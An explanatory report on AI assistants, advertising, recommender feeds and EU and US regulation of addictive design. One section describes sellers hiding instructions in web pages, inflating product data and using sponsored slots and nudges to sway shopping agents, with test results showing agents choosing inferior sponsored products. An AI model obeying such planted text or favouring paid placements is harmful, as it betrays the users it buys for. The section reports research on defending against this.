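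An assistant that learns more about Nina can also help her. Suppose the ad is always worth 5 to the advertiser, while the video is worth 8 to Nina on half of her evenings and nothing on the others. An assistant that can't tell which evenings are which always shows the ad, because the video is worth only 4 on average. If it can tell, it shows the video whenever she wants it, and her average gain rises from 0 to 4.

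One conversation may reveal both what Nina wants and when she is easy to persuade. OpenAI chooses ads using the topic of the conversation, the person's past chats and their reactions to earlier ads. Osmundson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that a language model interprets the person's intent across several turns of conversation. Kapoor and colleagues argue that today's targeted advertising is usually harmless to any one person, because it relies on statistical patterns and few people click. They expect an agent that knows its user like a close friend to be much more effective. Such knowledge also makes it harder for users to switch assistants, since a new one would have to learn about them from scratch.

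OpenAI's rules limit some of this. Advertisers receive only totals such as views and clicks, users can turn personalisation off, and ads can't appear near sensitive topics such as mental health. A company also has a commercial reason for restraint. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) notes that a more capable assistant makes ads more valuable, but users also lose more when ads get in the way. If users notice this, they may leave or pay for a plan without ads.

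Language models can also help users avoid ads. Wojtowicz and colleagues observe that a model can extract the useful part of a web page and leave out the ads, much as video recorders let people rewatch programmes without the commercials. If Nina's agent did this everywhere, she would see far fewer ads, but the sites she relies on would lose the income that funds their work. Lazar's user-side agent, the "attention guardian", addresses the problem of knowledge more directly, because no platform would have to hold Nina's profile.

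### Persuading the agent

An agent designed to serve its user's interests can still be misled. *Who Are We Recommending To?* (Abdollahpouri, Kretschman and colleagues, 2026), a paper written by Spotify employees, describes an emerging "agent attention economy", in which businesses compete for selection by agents instead of clicks from people. A flattering photograph may have little effect on software that reads product data, so sellers may inflate the data, publish synthetic content or hide instructions in a page. Sun (2026), in *A Position Paper on Recommender Systems in the Era of Autonomous Agents*, also warns that sellers could tailor product data to get past an agent's checks.

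Early tests suggest that sponsored placements can sway a shopping agent, even though it should be better than a tired person at comparing shops and checking products against a budget. In a test shop described in *CAVEAT* (2026), an agent built on GPT-5.6-Sol-low bought the best product every time when there were no sponsored placements, but only 63.3% of the time when there were. It bought one particular inferior product in none of 60 attempts, but in 48 of 60 after the researchers moved that product to a sponsored slot.

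Pouryousef and colleagues summarise studies that seem to contradict this, in which a "Sponsored" label made agents less likely to choose an item. Position may explain the difference, because the sponsored slots in *CAVEAT* were near the top of the results, and the same studies found that position and promotional wording also sway agents. The label had a weaker effect when the agent's instructions said it worked for a booking platform, so agents that serve a platform as well as the user may also be easier to sway.

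*A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) tested agents built on six leading models with the kinds of nudges that designers use on people, such as preselected options. The agents were highly susceptible. More reasoning mostly changed which nudges worked on them and didn't fully solve the problem.

Paid content aimed at agents is still rare. In November 2026, Pouryousef and colleagues examined servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for agents to call outside tools. Only 579 of the 101,363 servers they could open, or 0.57%, showed evidence of advertising. This is a lower bound, since many servers require a login. Only 9.3% of the ads carried an explicit sponsored label, and 64.9% of the links concealed where they led. Even when an ad is labelled, the user sees the label only if the model passes it on. The researchers propose attaching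 the disclosure to each item as separate data, so that an app could display it regardless of what the model writes.

Unpaid promotion may be harder to control. *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (2026) argues that companies can place promotional material in reviews and forums, and that models then retrieve it as evidence. Companies that hide their motives would do better than those that buy labelled ads, so honest advertisers would have a reason to hide theirs too.

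How much this matters for feeds depends on what an agent can check. Abdollahpouri and colleagues think delegation works best when people can state their preferences, software can verify the result, and mistakes do little harm. Reordering printer paper meets all three conditions. Choosing something to watch tonight meets only the last. No agent can verify that a film will move someone, so it has to rely on descriptions and reviews, which are the easiest things for promoters to manipulate. But Sun points out that people can't delegate the watching itself. Nina may never learn that her agent overpaid for a flight, but she will find out within minutes that a "fascinating" lecture is dull.

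### Losing practice at choosing

An agent that was loyal, discreet and hard to fool could still leave Nina less able to choose for herself. Schuster and Lazar worried about deskilling mainly from feeds that choose well enough to make people complacent. An agent that also compares, rejects and buys would take over more of the work. Kapoor and colleagues predict that people who rely on platform agents will have less and less opportunity to research purchases themselves, which would give platform companies more control over what people choose.

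People may also lose a way to find out what they like. Abdollahpouri and colleagues note that people often form their preferences by looking at options, as when someone shops for a dress for a friend's wedding. Nina might discover while browsing that she enjoys the history of food. If her agent showed her only what matched her stated interests, she might never learn this, and nothing would look like a mistake because every item would fit her instructions.

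Neither paper tested these arguments by measuring whether anyone became worse at choosing. Losing that skill would matter more for some choices than for others. People don't need to stay in practice at ordering printer paper, for example, and they could spend the time they save on choices they care about.

Lazar replies that an agent can support people's agency instead of bypassing it, by discussing what they want to want and why a certain post bothers them. Some of the technology for this already exists. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (Lin, Deldjoo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of recommenders built from agents, describes systems that could ask clarifying questions and point out trade-offs. Nina's agent could show her three videos that differ in some way she hasn't considered and ask which appeals to her. But each question uses up some of the time the agent was meant to save, so companies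 that compete on convenience may be tempted to leave such questions out.

The habit of comparing options may be especially worth keeping. In the flight test, users avoided the expensive ticket by asking for a table. Someone who has let an agent book every flight for five years may no longer know what a flight should cost, and so may see no reason to ask for one.

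## What the law asks of platforms

Comparison tables, mute buttons and daily limits help only people who think to use them, so many campaigners want the law to change the defaults. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) argue in *Digital Fairness Act* that addictive designs are a predictable result of business models that depend on engagement. If so, a company has a reason to offer only weak tools for leaving its app sooner, as TikTok allegedly did with its time-limit prompt for teenagers.

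### Who should have to open the settings

At present, a user who doesn't want autoplay has to find the setting and turn it off. EDRi's *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026), from a network of digital rights groups, proposes that features that encourage people to spend more time or money stay off until the user turns them on, with one clearly visible option to turn them off again. BEUC's *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), from a federation of consumer groups, also proposes that addictive design be off by default, and that companies have to prove they comply once consumers report possible misconduct.

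*Recommender Systems and Autonomy*, by Djeffal, Hitrova and Magrani, suggests a reason why people may never look for a setting. It compares recommenders to "soft power" in international relations, which works by attraction instead of force or payment. It also cites research in which people who knew about algorithms remained confident of their autonomy and did not account for the algorithms' influence on them.

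Apple, Google, TikTok and others have told the European Commission, the EU's executive, that the law already deals with these harms, according to EPC's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*. EU law does ban interfaces that "deceive or manipulate" users. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) accepts that existing law often covers such designs, but says they spread anyway because regulators had to establish unfairness through complex legal assessments.

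Another objection is that regulation overrides people's choices, as a compulsory stop after twenty videos would override the nurse's. This objection applies to some laws much more than others. The law Australia passed in 2024 to keep everyone under 16 off social media removes the choice, but if a rule turned autoplay off by default, the nurse could turn it back on with one tap.

| Measure | What it does | Stage reached |
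|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, Articles 27 and 38 | Requires an explanation of the ranking and, on the largest platforms, a feed without profiling | In force |
| EU guidelines on protecting minors | Recommend full resets and feedback that lasts | Voluntary, issued in 2025 |
| EU cases on TikTok's design and feed | Could lead to a fine and a redesigned app | Preliminary findings in February and November 2026 |
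| EU Digital Fairness Act | Would let people switch off features that encourage compulsive use | Proposed in November 2026 |
| Australia's "my feed, my way" | Would let people opt out of the algorithm | Proposal, as of September 2026 |
| New York's SAFE for Kids Act | Bars algorithmic feeds for under-18s without a parent's consent | Signed in 2024, to take effect 180 days after the state issues final rules |
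| California's law on addictive feeds | Sets similar limits | Signed in 2024; an appeals court declined to block the feed rules in September 2025 |
| *K.G.M. v. Meta* | Makes two companies pay damages for negligent design | Jury verdict in March 2026 |

### A right to a different feed

Article 27 of the Digital Services Act makes platforms explain the main factors in their rankings and how users can influence them. If a platform offers several ways to order a feed, users must be able to reach that choice directly. Article 38 applies only to the largest platforms and search engines. For each of their recommenders, they must offer at least one option that doesn't rely on profiling, which means using personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour. As Trattner points out, neither article gives people a general right to a full reset.

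Article 38 lets Nina refuse to have her behaviour used to rank her feed, but it doesn't guarantee her a calmer one. A platform could rank videos by how many people in her country had watched them, since that uses no data about her, and the provocative clip might still come first. The platform could also keep autoplay and infinite scroll. By the rough bounds calculated earlier for Facebook, at least a third of people's overuse would remain even with a chronological feed.

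Australia's proposal is more specific about what people would get instead. eNCA's *Amusing or addictive?* (2026), an AFP news report, describes a feed of updates from friends, family and pages the user follows. Such a feed would keep out the stranger's clip, but also any history video from a channel Nina hasn't discovered yet.

The effect of such a right depends on how many people use it. In a 2025 survey of more than 6,000 people in six countries, one in five said they would switch off personalised recommendations if they could. Saying so takes no effort, though, and actual use could be far lower. When Meta let people hide like counts, only 0.72% did.

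Suppose people spend 100 minutes a day on an app and those who switch cut their time by 20 minutes, roughly the drop in Meta's 2020 experiment on Facebook. Average use falls by 4 minutes if one in five people switch, but by only about 9 seconds if 0.72% do. The right could matter a great deal to the few who use it, but it would hardly change how most people spend their time.

The 20-minute figure may be wrong for people who choose the other feed themselves. Meta assigned feeds at random, whereas people who switch by choice may be light users who dislike tracking or heavy users who want to cut down, so comparing them with everyone else would not show the feed's effect. A regulator could require a platform to show a prompt about the non-profiled feed to a random group of users. If the prompt raised take-up from 5% to 15% and cut the group's average use by one minute a day, the people who switched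 because of it would have cut their use by an average of about 10 minutes a day. The platform should also report how many of those who switched were still using that feed a month later, since a quick return could mean that the alternative was poor.

### The cases against TikTok

The Digital Services Act also treats design as a source of risk. Article 34 requires very large platforms to assess the risks their systems create, and Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). The Commission has used these duties to challenge both how TikTok keeps people watching and what it shows them.

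The February 2026 finding concerned infinite scroll, autoplay and TikTok's highly personalised recommender. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that the Commission found that constantly rewarding users with new videos could put them into "autopilot mode". This state is close to what Kärki calls agency without autonomy. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless".

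The European Commission's preliminary finding in November, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, objects that the feed recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, even when that is content about sadness, isolation or body image. TikTok had identified some of these risks itself, but investigators found that it hadn't analysed them properly or set suitable safeguards. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that, according to officials, this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender.

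User controls are part of the dispute. Loupia (2026) writes in *C’est quoi ces « rabbit holes » dans lesquels TikTok enferme ses utilisateurs* that someone can press "Not interested" under a video about weight loss and still get more videos on the subject. TikTok calls the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and says it gives users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see.

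Both findings are preliminary, so TikTok can contest them before the Commission decides whether to impose a fine of up to 6% of annual turnover. In *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?*, Dittmer (2026) considers this process too slow, because regulators have to prove a breach without having first set clear standards. Dittmer wants binding design standards that companies would have to prove they meet. Unlike fixed standards, general duties can cover a feature that nobody had thought of when the law was written, but they give a company less idea in advance of what it must change.

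The Commission holds default settings to a higher standard when they protect minors. In July 2026 it made another preliminary finding, about the privacy of minors' accounts on TikTok. It objected, among other things, that children aged 13 to 15 could "easily" make a private account public (McNeil, 2026, *EU finds TikTok violates its digital rule book*). The 2025 guidelines on minors also recommend that feedback have swift, direct and lasting effects. The guidelines are voluntary, but the Commission uses them to assess whether a platform has met its legal duty to protect minors.

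### An off switch for adults

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would replace a 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) identifies this proposal and the KIDS Act, a separate proposal on children, as the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Parliament and the member states' governments have not yet taken positions. The rules would apply 12 months after the act entered into force, and the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026).

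Consumer law protects people's "transactional decisions", such as whether to buy something. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) points out that the proposal makes clear that continuing to use a service is also such a decision. An app could therefore treat Nina unfairly by manipulating her into watching for another fifty minutes, even if she bought nothing.

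Article 17 covers features such as autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling and streaks (rewards for using an app day after day). People could switch off any feature that a company designed to encourage compulsive use, or could reasonably have foreseen would encourage it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, calls this an off switch. Because foreseeability would be enough, a regulator wouldn't have to show that anyone at the company meant to keep Nina from answering Sam, which avoids the problem Graff raised about manipulation. The regulator would still have to tell addictive features from merely engaging ones.

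The Commission considered turning such features off by default for everyone. Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at EDRi, reports that the Commission rejected the idea partly over concerns about disrupting business models and the consumer experience. Each of these concerns weakens the other. If most people value autoplay, they will turn it back on and companies will lose little. Companies will lose a lot only if many people leave it off, which would suggest that those people didn't care much about it. The concern about consumers is stronger if turning features on takes many steps, but the law could require only one.

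The public consultation gives campaigners some support. Agence Europe's *European citizens want Commission to take stronger action to regulate addictive designs* (2025) reports that 72% of respondents wanted new binding rules. Among those who supported EU action on addictive design, 58% wanted such features to be opt-in. But people who answer consultations usually care about the subject already, and the 58% excludes everyone who opposed action.

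Domínguez de Olazábal also fears a repeat of cookie banners. Companies made refusing cookies tedious, people grew tired of the banners, and their frustration became an argument against privacy law. The proposal offers some protection by banning interface designs that undermine compliance with its digital rules. It is less clear whether a company could use the off switch as a defence. Domínguez de Olazábal argues that a manipulative autoplay design should remain unlawful even if Nina could have turned it off.

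### Feeds for minors, and free speech

An off switch probably suits teenagers least. Allcott and colleagues suggest that adolescents may not yet have settled views about how much social media is good for them, and so may have little interest in limiting their use. New York's SAFE for Kids Act gives the decision to parents instead. This is easier to justify than overruling an adult, but it doesn't give the teenager control. It also disadvantages teenagers who use social media to find people with similar experiences outside their own town, because a feed limited to accounts they already follow is a poor way to find anyone new.

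In the United States, such laws also face the objection that ordering posts is a form of speech. The Supreme Court said in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts by its own standards, but it did not decide whether this applies to a feed that responds only to how users behave. A platform therefore has a stronger free-speech claim if it describes its ranking as an editorial judgement, though that description weakens its claim that it merely gives people what they choose.

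NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, sued over California's law. In September 2025 a federal appeals court declined to block the law's limits on feeds for all platforms, because whether a feed is expressive may depend on how each platform builds it. Individual companies could still bring their own challenges. The court did block a requirement to hide like counts from minors by default, so a change that strongly affects behaviour can still be hard to defend in court.

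### Paying for harm afterwards

Lawsuits can make companies pay for a harmful design without any new law about feeds. In *K.G.M. v. Meta*, jurors in Los Angeles decided that Meta and Google had designed their platforms negligently and should pay $6 million, as Allcott and colleagues report. The case was the first to reach trial among thousands of lawsuits about social media addiction.

Six million dollars means little to either company, but 2,000 similar cases with the same outcome would total $12 billion, enough to affect what a company builds. Allcott and colleagues think that liability could give platforms a stronger incentive to take account of the harm their designs do to users. Liability also leaves engineers free to find the best solution, whereas a ban on infinite scroll might lead them to replace it with something just as hard to leave.

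Liability's main weakness is that a negligence verdict gives companies little guidance. A company may remove whatever would look worst to the next jury, even if another feature does more to keep people watching against their will. Liability also does little for people who suffer small harms. Nina is unlikely to sue over one forgotten message, though millions of such evenings may do more harm in total than the few cases severe enough for court.

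### Off switches, corrections and defaults

When Meta hid like counts by default, 35% of people left them hidden, but only 0.72% hid them when the counts were shown by default. If the two groups were alike, about 34% of people keep whichever setting they are given. A law that requires only an off switch lets the company decide for this third of users, while a law that requires "off" as the default lets lawmakers decide. Under either law, the setting these users keep doesn't show what they would want after some thought.

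Platforms could also set no default and ask people to choose. Most participants in the 2020 experiment by Allcott and colleagues set limits once a survey guided them through it. The researchers propose that platforms regularly prompt people to consider limits, or start everyone with a limit that they can change or remove. Asking people when they first install the app would be less tiresome than prompting them regularly, and the question would come before any video was playing.

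The case for turning a feature off by default is stronger for autoplay than for ranking. Users who miss autoplay can turn it back on with a tap, but those who start with an unranked feed may never find out what a good ranking would have shown them. People in the Twitter study also slightly preferred the ranked tweets. So for adults, it makes more sense to keep ranking on by default and make it adjust to users' corrections.

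Trattner wants the law to require that pauses and removals last for their stated term. Trattner also thinks people should be able to suspend one inferred interest without losing the rest, and that the platform should explain what it will show instead. Trattner accepts that testing whether users' corrections last wouldn't show that they improve anyone's mental health.

Suppose a seventeen-year-old watches sad videos for a week after a break-up, and his feed fills with them. A non-profiled feed would no longer be based on what he watched that week, but he would also lose the football and cookery videos he likes. A lasting correction would remove only the sad videos, but he would have to notice the pattern and want it to end, which may be hardest when he is most miserable. A default limit on how many such videos the feed shows in a row would protect him even if he did nothing.

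Such a limit also has a drawback, because the platform would have to decide which subjects are too sad. A widow who finds comfort in other people's accounts of grief might see fewer of them just when she wants them. She should be able to lift the limit, and it should stay lifted for the same reason that a topic she has excluded should stay excluded.
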